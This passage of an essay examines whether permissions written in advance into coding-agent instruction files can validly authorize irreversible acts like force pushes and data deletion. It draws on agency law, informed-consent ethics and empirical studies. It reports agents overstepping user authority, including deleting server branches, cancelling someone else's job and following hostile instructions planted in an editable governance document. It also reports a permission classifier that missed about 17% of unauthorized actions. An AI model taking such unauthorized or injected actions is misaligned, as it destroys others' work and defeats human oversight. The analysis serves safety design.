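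The Act also supplies default limits, such as a cap on the size of gifts. Agent developers could do the same. If a file permits force pushes without specifying which branches, the agent could apply the permission only to branches created in its own session. This seems a better default than applying it to every branch or to none.

### Where the legal analogy fails

None of this law applies directly to Claude or Codex, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) warn against equating software with human agents. In one of their examples, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight, and the agent spends $150. A human agent may have to pay the $50 difference, but a software agent can't.

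The risk of liability gives a human agent a reason to ask first. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and that an AI agent can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. An AI agent also has no single principal, because the model's trainer, the harness developer and the user all shape what it does. Kolt adds that nobody has settled how to determine what an AI agent "knows", which makes it hard to apply a legal test that depends on what the agent knew.

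The standard of interpretation is still useful even though nobody can sue an agent, because a developer can test an agent on whether a reasonable reader in its position would take the words to cover the act. The lack of a deterrent is a reason for agents to interpret doubtful permissions more narrowly than a human assistant might. An agent can overreach while trying to help, even though it earns no commission and so has less incentive to stretch a permission. Anthropic has measured how often its classifier fails to stop this kind of overreach.

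### When a classifier mistakes approval for consent

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported how well its permission classifier distinguishes authorized actions from unauthorized ones. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go beyond what the user authorized.

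The full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the unauthorized ones, or about nine of the 52. The filter alone missed 6.6% of unauthorized actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower stage removed most of the needless interruptions but also approved some unauthorized actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% figure is rough, because the standard 95% interval for nine misses in 52 cases is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

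In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, it took "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for review) as consent to a force push. In other sessions, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

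A standing authorization could cause this mistake repeatedly. Anthropic's examples come from what users said or approved during a session, so applying them to CLAUDE.md is an inference. But the classifier also reads that file, including the March line's "force-push" and "do not ask", every time. If "clean up the PR" can mislead the classifier, a sentence that names the operation probably can too.

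Precise wording solves only part of the problem, as two cases from Anthropic's internal incident log show. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern it had built for old ones, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Clearer wording would have helped. In the other, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name. The request was clear enough, but the agent didn't know which job was the user's, and the one it chose might have been somebody else's. It needed to look up the owner or ask. Auto mode should block both actions.

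Permission can also expand when one agent passes work to another. Coding agents often give part of a task to a subagent, which receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that every task then looks fully authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. The American Law Institute has a broadly similar rule for human agents, who may appoint subagents only if they have authority to do so.

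### Four ways to word the permission

The force-push part of the March line shows how much the wording can determine what an authorization covers. The interpretations below assume a reasonable reader with no other evidence of what the engineer meant. Two of the wordings mention a rebase, which replays a branch's commits on top of newer work and so rewrites the branch's history.

| Wording in the file | What it covers | What it leaves open |
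|---|---|---|
| "Keep the branches tidy. Do not ask." | Reversible housekeeping, such as removing local copies of branches that the team has already merged | Whether the agent may touch the server at all |
| "Force-push when you need to. Do not ask." | A force push that the current task requires, on the branch where the agent is working | Whether it extends to the main branch or to other people's branches |
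| "Force-push feature branches after a rebase." | Any feature branch that the agent has just rebased as part of its task | Whether it extends to feature branches that several people share |
| "After a rebase, use `git push --force-with-lease` on branches starting with `agent/`, but only if you made every commit you would replace. Otherwise, ask." | That command, on those branches, under that condition | Very little about scope |

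The last wording needs the condition about who made the commits because `--force-with-lease` normally protects only work that the agent hasn't yet downloaded. An agent that has downloaded a colleague's commits can pass the check and still overwrite them.

Even the most exact wording permits a kind of act, so it could authorize hundreds of pushes that nobody has seen. But it lets someone who has never met the engineer tell whether a particular push is covered. "Do not ask" does not extend what the looser wordings cover, because it tells the agent not to ask whether a push is allowed but does not supply the answer.

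"Old data" is harder to define than "force-push" because which data counts as old changes over time. A customer's records could be clearly outside the permission in March and arguably inside it by November, even if nobody edited the instruction file or touched the records. Even "older than 30 days" needs a limit on what kind of data it covers.

### A file the runner has never read

Precise wording doesn't establish whose permission the line gives. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow lawful instructions from its principal and from anyone the principal has designated to give them. If the colleague is the principal in November, the engineer's line counts only if the colleague has designated her.

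Anyone who starts an agent in a shared repository arguably accepts the repository's instructions, much as a visitor accepts the rules of a building. This argument is convincing for a rule about branch names but less so for permission to destroy data, because people who accept rules without reading them normally expect ordinary ones.

Alternatively, the company may be the principal, with both the engineer and the colleague acting for it. In that case, if the engineer had the power to issue the line, it is a company instruction, and the colleague's ignorance of it matters less. On a small team, the two may be closer to what the American Law Institute calls coprincipals, who appoint one agent together. It is still unclear what the agent should do if one of them permits force pushes and the other does not know about the permission.

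Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts that considered who is accountable for an agent's actions. They argue that a person who oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. When a colleague inherits an engineer's instruction file, these are split between the two people. The colleague can stop the agent but doesn't know about the line authorizing irreversible actions, and the engineer who does isn't in the session. Before its first irreversible action, the agent could quote the line to the colleague and say who wrote it. The colleague could then adopt the permission or refuse it.

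The agent may also be unable to tell whether the line's author was entitled to write it. Cheong and colleagues describe experiments by Shapira and others in which agents followed hostile instructions in a governance document that outsiders could edit. The agents then attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorized emails. An instruction file in an open-source project has a similar weakness if the maintainers accept strangers' changes without careful review.

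### Whose losses an author can accept

The engineer gave the permission, but colleagues, customers or strangers could bear most of the loss. Arguably, she had no right to accept that loss for them, because people can waive only their own claims. She can accept the loss of her own commits, but her teammates still have claims against anyone who destroys theirs. On this view, permission to force-push covers only branches that contain nobody else's work, however generally it is worded.

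Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a similar limit for agents that operate online accounts. Account holders can delegate only privileges they already have, so the agent can't exceed the account's permissions. Zhang and Xu also warn that if users had complete control over delegation, some of the risks would fall on the platform, counterparties and other users, and agent providers would invest too little in safety. But an account's permissions can be broader than its holder's authority. On a small team, every engineer's account may be able to delete the production database, which doesn't give each engineer the right to do it.

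By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that affect other people, such as changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create. However, the user can clear most of these blocks by explicitly asking for the action, and the people affected have no say in that decision.

Organizations routinely let one person overwrite or delete work without the consent of everyone affected. A release manager may overwrite a branch, for example, and an administrator may delete a former employee's files. An employer usually owns the code that its employees write at work, so a teammate's claim to keep particular commits depends largely on the company's working rules, and the company can let somebody override those rules. If the engineer leads the project, her instruction to "force-push without asking" could be a proper use of her power.

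This reply works inside an organization, but it makes the permission depend on the engineer's role, which the March line doesn't record. The company authorizes the engineer, she instructs the agent, and neither can pass on more authority than they have. Being able to edit CLAUDE.md is poor evidence of authority over the production database, because a junior developer may be able to edit it too.

A company may also want to keep some decisions with a particular person. Under the American Law Institute's rules, if a principal can't delegate an act, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's own. A company rule that a named engineer must personally approve each release would work much the same way. If she writes "deploy when tests pass" in the instruction file, the agent may release the software, but nobody will have given the approval the company requires.

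The reply is weaker for people outside the organization, because the company can also waive only its own claims. It doesn't need its customers' permission for every release, since they have no general claim against a redesigned login page. But it may well owe them a duty to keep the records it promised to keep and to protect their confidential information, and an engineer can't release it from those duties by adding a line to an instruction file.

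The recipient of an agent's message can't see the limits in the instruction file. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties who deal with an agent, and they mention an airline chatbot that authorized a lower fare than company policy allowed. Agency law covers such situations under the doctrine of apparent authority. As the American Law Institute defines it, an agent "or other actor" can affect a principal's legal position if a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority, and the belief is traceable to something the principal did. If the file permits only status updates, but the agent uses the company's support address to promise a customer a refund, the company might still have to pay.

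## Whether permission written in advance can be informed

Even if everyone agrees on what the March line covers, the engineer may not have known enough to permit it, since she wrote it without seeing the branch or the data as they stand in November. People who think an instruction file can never authorize an irreversible action can turn this gap into an argument:

1. Consent is valid only if the person giving it understands the material facts, meaning the facts that matter to her decision.
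2. For an irreversible action, the material facts include how things stand when the action happens, such as whose commits are on the branch and whether a backup exists.
3. The author of an instruction file can't know those facts when she writes it.
4. So an instruction file never gives valid consent to an irreversible action.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it would also rule out some ordinary arrangements. A homeowner going abroad might tell her gardener to cut down any tree that dies while she is away. She doesn't know which trees will die, and cutting one down is irreversible.

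*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a rule for robots that comes close to this conclusion. A robot must always get fresh consent for a fully irreversible action. For other actions, whether it must ask again depends on a score that combines how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many robots have passed the task along, and how vague the consent was. In one scenario, a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy", and the robots it instructs prepare to throw out expired items from the kitchen. The system stops them and shows the resident a list.

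Asking seems right the first time, since few people think of tidying as throwing things away. But suppose the resident answers, "Yes, and from now on bin anything a week past its date." Under Haklidir's rule, the robot would still have to ask about the next carton of milk, although she has already answered that question knowing that food would be thrown away. The rule applies regardless of how well informed an advance permission was.

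### What informed consent requires

The premise about understanding comes from medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and competent. The usual account has four conditions: the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, nobody else controls her decision, and she is capable of making it.

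The engineer probably met the last two easily. Disclosure fits her case less well, because nobody asked for her permission or explained the risks. That may not matter if she already knew them. A doctor has little need to explain an operation to a patient who specializes in it, and an engineer who has repaired a bad force push knows what one does. But if the agent drafted the line and she only accepted it, the agent was in effect asking for consent and should have explained the risks it knew about.

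Understanding is the difficult condition to meet. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose 1986 book did much to shape the modern account of informed consent, set a high standard for it. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, describe this kind of view as requiring a research volunteer to understand every fact about the study that he would consider relevant to his decision. By that standard, the argument against instruction files looks strong. The engineer would surely have considered a teammate's unfinished work relevant, and in March she couldn't have known it would be there.

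Millum and Bromwich reject the standard because of two cases about an experimental drug. In the first, the researcher knows of two risks, discloses both, and warns that there may be others nobody has discovered. In the second, she also knows of a third risk but doesn't disclose it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Something other than his ignorance of the third risk must therefore invalidate his consent in the second. Millum and Bromwich argue that it is the control the researcher gains over his decision by withholding something he would expect to hear.

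They require the person consenting to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The engineer could meet this standard without knowing anything about November. She could also fail it if she copied "do not ask" from a stranger's template without realizing that it gives permission at all, or wrote "clean up old data" without knowing what she had permitted.

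Current practice seems to fit the lower standard better. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Research continued much as before. Perhaps ethicists either don't really believe that every gap in understanding invalidates consent or tolerate a lot of invalid consent.

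Even if the standard for valid consent is low, some valid consent isn't good enough to act on. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would implant a device in his brain. He may understand enough to give valid consent, but enrolling him still seems wrong. They attribute this to a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. This suggests asking much more of an author whose instruction file permits deleting customer records than of one whose file permits force pushes to a scratch branch.

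Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can't be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. Even a person who approves a single force push while looking at the branch leaves things out, such as her assumptions about backups. If all consent is general to some degree, generality alone can't invalidate the engineer's consent.

O'Neill's earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), is less helpful to the engineer. It points out that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't transfer even to closely related descriptions. The engineer's agreement to "force-push" therefore doesn't cover "destroy the only copy of a teammate's work", even if one command does both in November. This is a problem for confirmations too, because a runner who approves `git push --force` may not know that it will destroy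 anything.

### Consent to research nobody has planned

Medical researchers often want to keep blood or tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. Since 2019, US federal rules have let them ask for **broad consent**, a single permission to store identifiable samples or data and use them in later research. The donor can't know the details of those studies when she signs, so the practice tests whether people must know the facts at the time of the act for their permission to be informed.

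In interviews for *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, a study in Ghana and Kenya, one person called broad consent to future research "certainly not valid" because nobody can explain the risks of research that doesn't exist yet. The public may be more accepting. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports that participants judged both general and specific information sufficient for valid consent, although they rated specific information higher (6.49 on average, against 5.79). This suggests that broad consent is compatible with most people's idea of valid consent, but a survey can't settle whether it is valid.

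The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the donor's consent to permit them. Researchers must also state how long they may use the material, which can be indefinitely. Unless they plan to tell the donor about each study, they must warn her that they won't, and that she "might have chosen not to consent" to some of them. An instruction file could easily include a similar warning: "The agent will not tell you about each deletion, and you might have refused some of them." An engineer who would hesitate to sign that warning probably shouldn't write "do not ask" in the file.

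Broad consent is easier to accept because it covers only the reuse of material and information, and because there is oversight of later studies. Investigators can't use it for a trial of a children's asthma drug, for example, because they would be giving the drug to someone (Maloy and Bass, 2020, *Understanding Broad Consent*). *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance, because the donor trusts a committee to judge each later study. Researchers can also publish regular updates on current studies and let donors withdraw, which *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* suggests could address worries about information and control.

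An instruction file can describe a category of action as well as a consent form can. It usually has no committee overseeing it, although a permission classifier or a careful reviewer provides part of that oversight. A bigger difference is that broad consent covers only certain kinds of act. Letting an agent read old records for a new purpose resembles reusing stored tissue. Deleting the records is closer to giving someone a drug, so broad consent offers little support for an instruction like "clean up old data".

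### Living wills

A living will records which medical treatments a person wants if she later becomes unable to decide. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that her earlier decision should govern even if she later has dementia and seems content, because it expresses her convictions about how her life as a whole should go. Rebecca Dresser replied that people who sign these documents know little about life with dementia, and that the patient's present interests should count. Dresser's reply resembles the premise that people who write instruction files can't know the facts an agent will later face. Dworkin's argument doesn't much help an engineer who authorizes force pushes in advance, because such permission hardly ever expresses a deep conviction.

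In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued that living wills work only if people have one, know what they will want, express it clearly, and get the document to whoever is deciding, and if that person then understands and follows it. They concluded that living wills mostly fail on all five counts and that governments should stop promoting them.

The most worrying evidence for instruction files concerns whether people know what they will want later. A pooled analysis of 11 studies found that only about 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods as short as two years. In another study, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. They chose it 12% of the time when it was described negatively and 30% when it was described positively, and 77% of them changed their minds at least once. People also have trouble noticing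 that their views have changed, which makes them less likely to update their written instructions.

The engineer's preferences may be steadier than these, because deciding about old records is easier than imagining one's own death. But wording could well influence her too. "Clean up old data" makes deletion sound like housekeeping, and she might have hesitated over "permanently delete customer records without asking". Adding detail doesn't always help. Fagerlin and Schneider write that early living wills were too vague to apply, while later ones contained more questions than patients could understand.

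Instruction files are much more likely than living wills to reach whoever must act on them. In one hospital study, only 16% of patients who had completed a living will had the form in their chart, whereas a harness loads the main instruction file in every session. The document may also help an agent more than it would help a relative. Spouses and children predicted patients' wishes correctly about 70% of the time, whether or not they had read the living will. Emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted better when they had read it. An agent at the start of a session is more like the emergency doctor, since it may know almost nothing about the engineer except what she wrote.

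Relying on a living will is justified mainly because the patient can no longer answer. That justification doesn't apply to the engineer's file, because the agent can usually still ask her, or somebody else on the team if she has left. An overnight job is a partial exception, because an answer may not arrive until morning, but waiting a few hours seldom does as much harm as losing the records would.

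Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a power of attorney for medical decisions because the person appointed will know more when the time comes than the patient could have known in advance. An instruction file can similarly leave a decision to someone else. A standing instruction such as "Ask whoever is on call before deleting customer records" doesn't require its author to foresee which records the agent will find.

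### Binding a later self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A **Ulysses contract** applies this idea to psychiatry. Someone with bipolar disorder, for instance, might ask her doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses then. The arrangement is controversial, but it makes sense when she has had earlier episodes and has good reason to trust her judgment now over her judgment during an episode.

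For the engineer, this reason points the other way. In November she could look at the branch, so she would be better placed to decide than she was in March. If "do not ask" shuts her out, it gives the less informed decision priority over the more informed one. (It also binds the colleague, who never agreed to be tied to anything.)

A prohibition can be a much better Ulysses contract, because the person writing it may have a reason to distrust her later self. An engineer who knows that she cuts corners when a release is late might write, "Never deploy after 10 p.m., even if I tell you to." It is hard to say whether an agent should hold her to this, since under OpenAI's rules a later instruction from the user normally replaces an earlier one.

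The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes waivers that a person can take back from waivers that she can't. A patient who says "decide for me unless I ask to take over again" can recover nearly everything she gave up. Giving up the right to leave a clinical trial is far more troubling, and may be impossible. The instruction "Do not ask" is easiest to defend if it works like the patient's request. The engineer gives up being asked before each act, but she and the colleague can still tell the agent to stop.

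### Consenting to a policy

Defenders of standing authorization can reply that the engineer adopted a policy, so she needed to understand the policy rather than the facts of each case. People do the same when they let an electricity company take each month's bill from their bank account. They don't know what they will owe in February, but they know what the payments are for, roughly how large they tend to be, and how to cancel.

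This reply is convincing, and it undermines the premise that the material facts must include those at the moment of the act. Those facts determine whether a particular deletion is a mistake. An informed decision to permit deletions in general depends on other facts, such as how often mistakes are likely to happen and how bad they could be, and an author can know a good deal about these in advance. Some philosophers go further and hold that consent can be valid even when a person understands the risks poorly, if she knows that she does and still prefers to go ahead.

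Acknowledging that "something might go wrong" doesn't count for much, because everyone already knows it. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor blanket permission to do whatever seems best, and an engineer who accepts unspecified risks gives the agent nearly the same permission. If she wants to rely on having accepted a policy, she should know what kind of act she is permitting, the worst that one mistake could do and to whom, how likely a mistake is each time, and how many times the agent will use the permission.

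A policy can also include steps that its author overlooks. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a provider the user's address while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address. A user who permitted "book me a table" may have thought about the dinner but not about failed attempts.

### Five hundred uses of one line

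Because the author writes the line only once, it is easy to forget how many times it will be used. Suppose each force push under the line has a 0.2% chance of being unwanted, meaning the engineer would have refused it if she had seen the facts. For a single push, that risk is negligible.

Call the chance of an unwanted act *p* and the number of acts *n*. If the acts are independent, the chance that all of them are fine is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one unwanted act is:

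1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

After 500 force pushes, there is about a 63% chance that at least one was unwanted. At roughly three per working day, a team that started in March would reach 500 by November.

| Uses of the line | Chance of at least one unwanted act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

An engineer who would accept no more than a 5% chance of even one unwanted push would therefore accept only about 25 uses of the line. To keep the chance under 5% across all 500 uses, the error rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

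The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one unwanted act doesn't change the chance of another. Real mistakes often cluster. If the agent misunderstands "old data", it may make the same mistake every time. In the extreme case, there is a 0.2% chance that the agent has misread the line from the start and all 500 acts are unwanted, and otherwise all 500 are fine. The chance of any unwanted act is then only 0.2%, but the average number is still one, because *n* × *p* is 1 with or without independence. An author should therefore consider the worst run of mistakes as well as the chance of a single one.

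Whether one unwanted act in 500 is acceptable depends on how much harm it does. Confirming 500 pushes at 30 seconds each would take a little over four hours. If a bad push takes an hour to repair, the standing permission saves time overall, even if the runner would have caught every mistake (and people who see many prompts tend to approve them by reflex). If the act is a deletion that could destroy the only copy of the customer records, saving four hours does not justify skipping the confirmation.

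The 0.2% rate is only an illustration, and a real author would have to estimate her own. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a team has made 300 force pushes without an unwanted one, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, again assuming independence. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one unwanted push in the next 500 would be over 99%.

### The version of the argument that survives

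The original argument fails because it requires knowledge of each case, which people don't have when they agree to donate tissue or set up automatic payments. A narrower version avoids this problem by requiring only that the author of an instruction file have a realistic idea of how much harm a permission could do over all its uses. Without that, the file doesn't give informed consent to an irreversible kind of act.

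Under this version, the three parts of the March line get different results. The engineer could have given informed permission for force pushes if she knew that the host keeps overwritten commits and roughly how often the agent would push. Her permission for "Deploy when tests pass" could also have been informed if she knew what the tests miss and what a bad release might do to customers before anyone rolled it back. Her permission for "Clean up old data" was almost certainly not informed, because she couldn't estimate the worst loss without deciding which data she meant, and nothing in the line suggests that she had.

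Part of the premise about timing also holds, because new information can limit what the agent may do with an informed permission. US research rules require investigators, where appropriate, to promise volunteers any significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The agent in November is in a similar position if it finds a stranger's commits on the branch, because it then knows something that the engineer didn't know and would have wanted to hear. Nobody hid anything from her in March, so her consent to the policy may still be valid. But an agent that pushes anyway acts much like the researcher who kept quiet about the third risk, and "do not ask" is a poor excuse if the engineer wrote it without imagining that the agent would have something to tell her.

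## When a standing authorization lapses

Even if the engineer's permission was clear and well informed in March, it may have ended by November. It could have ended on a date she set, when the job it was given for was complete, when somebody withdrew it, or when circumstances changed so much that she would no longer agree. The March line has no end date, but any of the other three could have ended the permission.

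### Dates, finished jobs and withdrawals

An expiry date is the easiest limit to apply because the agent only has to check the current date. OpenAI's shutdown timer works this way, and some payment systems for agents put an expiry date in each mandate.

Haklidir also sets a start and end time for the consent given to a robot, but other factors can end it sooner. In one example, a hospital patient agrees to "daily care assistance". Three hours later, a bedside robot that received the task through a chain of other robots is about to give her medicine. The risk score is 0.495, above the limit of 0.45, so the robot must ask her again. Without the 0.075 added for elapsed time, the score would be 0.42 and the robot could go ahead. On these numbers, her consent lasts about 72 minutes, while a completely specific consent would have lasted 3.6 hours. The weights are only illustrative, but it makes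 sense for a vague permission to expire sooner than a precise one.

A permission can also outlive its purpose. Perhaps the engineer wrote "clean up old data" because the team was moving to a new database. If the move finished in May, an agent that deletes records in November is using the permission for something else. The agent can't tell, because the instruction gives no reason. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, found that 74.0% of directives gave no reason.

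Some instructions show when their job is complete. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes a project that forbids new uses of an interface library and explains that the team is removing it. The code imported the library 132 times when the team wrote the rule and 74 times when Ghimire and Damian checked. Anyone can repeat the count, and the removal is complete when it reaches zero. "Delete the tables left over from the old database" is similar, because eventually there will be no such tables left to delete.

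A principal who revokes an agent's authority must notify the agent, and the notice is usually the revocation itself, according to the old legal textbook reproduced in Chest of Books' *Sec. 91. By Terms Of Original Agreement*. In an instruction file, the obvious way to give notice is to delete the line that grants the authority. This probably works, since *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of the instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of task, reports that agents follow deletions as well as additions.

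But there may be other copies of the line. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files had them in two or more formats. They compared 386 pairs of matching sections and judged that 16.1% would lead agents to behave differently. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since September 2026, so it might still read a permission there after someone deletes it from CLAUDE.md. Old branches also keep the old text. It is safer to replace the permission with an explicit withdrawal, such as "Never force-push. This cancels the permission from March." An agent that finds a leftover copy can then at least report the conflict.

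### When the engineer would no longer agree

In agency law, an agent's authority can end even if nobody withdraws it. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, authority ends as the two parties agreed, or when new circumstances mean the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent".

The size of a change matters less than whether it would likely lead the principal to answer differently. The team could double between March and November without affecting a permission to force-push branches that only the agent uses, but a single commit from a stranger to one of those branches could end the permission for that branch.

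The rule also depends on what the agent has grounds to conclude. Suppose the backups failed last week and nobody has noticed. The engineer would object to a deletion if she knew, but the agent has no reason to think she would, so its authority continues even though she may lose the data.

A durable power of attorney is an exception to the rule that an agent's authority ends when the principal permanently loses the mental capacity to act for herself. Under the Restatement, the principal can write a document that keeps the authority in force after she loses capacity, or that takes effect only then. People want this because they most need someone to act for them when they are incapacitated, and by then they can no longer appoint anyone.

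A durable power of attorney survives the principal's incapacity, but not necessarily other changes. A son authorized to sell his mother's house to pay for her care has good reason to stop if he learns that an insurer is already paying for it.

"Do not ask" is not a durability clause, because it doesn't mention any change after which the permission should still apply. An author who wants one could write, "You may keep force-pushing to `agent/` branches if I leave the team." A later reader would then know that she had considered that case and wanted the permission to continue.

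### Four changes between March and November

In March, the project's database might have been a staging copy full of invented customers. In August, the team might have launched and, to save work, put real customers on the same database without renaming it. An agent could find signs of the change, such as payment records or orders from that morning, but only if it looked, and a command that deletes records by date doesn't display them first. The word "staging" in the database's name would be falsely reassuring, and good test data can look real. Agents have confused environments in real incidents.

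An agent can much more easily detect that a solo branch has become shared. After downloading the branch's latest state, the agent can run one command to list everyone who has committed to the branch. However, it can't see work that a colleague has built on the branch but hasn't pushed, and two people who commit from the same account will look like one.

Backups are harder to check. Someone can cancel the nightly backup without changing anything in the repository. An agent with access to the hosting account can look up the date of the last backup, but an agent working only in the code cannot. Even a recent backup may fail to restore.

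If the engineer leaves, version control still shows that she wrote the line and has committed nothing since August, but the same would be true if she were on holiday or had moved to another team. A permission she issued for the company can continue after she leaves, like any other company policy. If the permission was only her own, it ends when she leaves, because she can no longer agree to what the agent does under it.

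Her departure also makes it less likely that anyone will remove the line. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical instruction file had one author. On average, the most active contributor made 96% of the recorded edits to an AGENTS.md file and 91% of those to a CLAUDE.md file. Only about 19% of files named an owner or contact. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's.

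### Does the agent have to look?

Agency law expects an agent to interpret its instructions reasonably, taking account of circumstances "of which the agent has notice", in the words of the Restatement that Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes. Notice covers what the agent has reason to know as well as what it actually knows, so an agent can't escape the duty by choosing not to look. This is a middle position between requiring an agent to rule out every possible change, which would keep it from ever finishing a task, and letting it ignore everything outside the user's request, which would let it push over a stranger's commits.

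A workable rule for an instruction file would be that the agent checks the facts a permission obviously depends on, if checking takes little effort. Before a force push, it should list the branch's authors. Before deleting data, it should look for a recent backup. If it can't establish these facts and the loss would be serious, it should ask or choose a reversible action, such as archiving the records.

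An agent should at least respond to a change it has already noticed, but an experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) suggests that current agents may not. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one set of coding conventions and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

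The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the file's status as an instruction, since models learn to give tool output, including the code they read, lower priority than instructions. If this is right, the March line has a worrying advantage over the evidence against it, because "force-push" is an instruction and the stranger's name in the list of commits is tool output.

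Xu and Wu largely fixed the problem by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence wouldn't help with the March line, since no coding convention shows whether a branch is shared. A version for permissions might be, "If you find something that whoever wrote a permission probably didn't expect, treat the permission as ended and ask." The experiment covered coding conventions in unattended runs, so it is only indirect evidence of how agents would treat permission to delete data, or of whether a sentence like this would work.

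### How often people revisit their instruction files

If agents can't be relied on to notice lapsed permissions, people have to remove them. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of popular open-source projects had edited their instruction files at least once after creating them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) included much less popular projects and found that 59% to 67% of files had changed, depending on the tool. However, most rule files for the code editor Cursor had not changed since they were created, according to research summarized in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026).

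Private companies may maintain their instruction files less well than famous open-source projects do. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied repositories at 27 companies and found that developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them. The comparison is rough because this study also counted files that define agents and commands, and it covered only about 14 months.

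People can also edit a file without reviewing every line in it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions stayed below 15 words for every type of file. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 individual instructions and found that the longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. He estimates that 74.5% would never be deleted individually, although many disappear when somebody rewrites the whole file.

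He thinks this happens because people forget why an instruction is there, and deleting it might break something. That fits the March line well. A colleague who comes across "Do not ask" in October may leave it alone because somebody presumably had a reason for it. So the line's survival for eight months is poor evidence that anyone still agrees with it.

Some of what survives is out of date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 356 repositories and found that 23.0% of them contained references to code that no longer existed. The figure is approximate, because only 32 of the 50 flagged references they inspected by hand were clearly genuine cases. Xu and Wu give an example from OpenAI's Codex repository, where for 24 days AGENTS.md contained an instruction for agents to update a document that somebody had already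 deleted.

Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 mentions of file and folder paths that were correct when written. About one went out of date per 100 months of observation. Developers corrected or removed 61% of the outdated ones, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. At the time of the study, the rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

Outdated permissions are probably harder to catch than outdated file paths. A wrong path tends to make a command fail, and then somebody fixes it. An outdated permission to delete data causes no error, and a checker that looks for missing files would not detect it.

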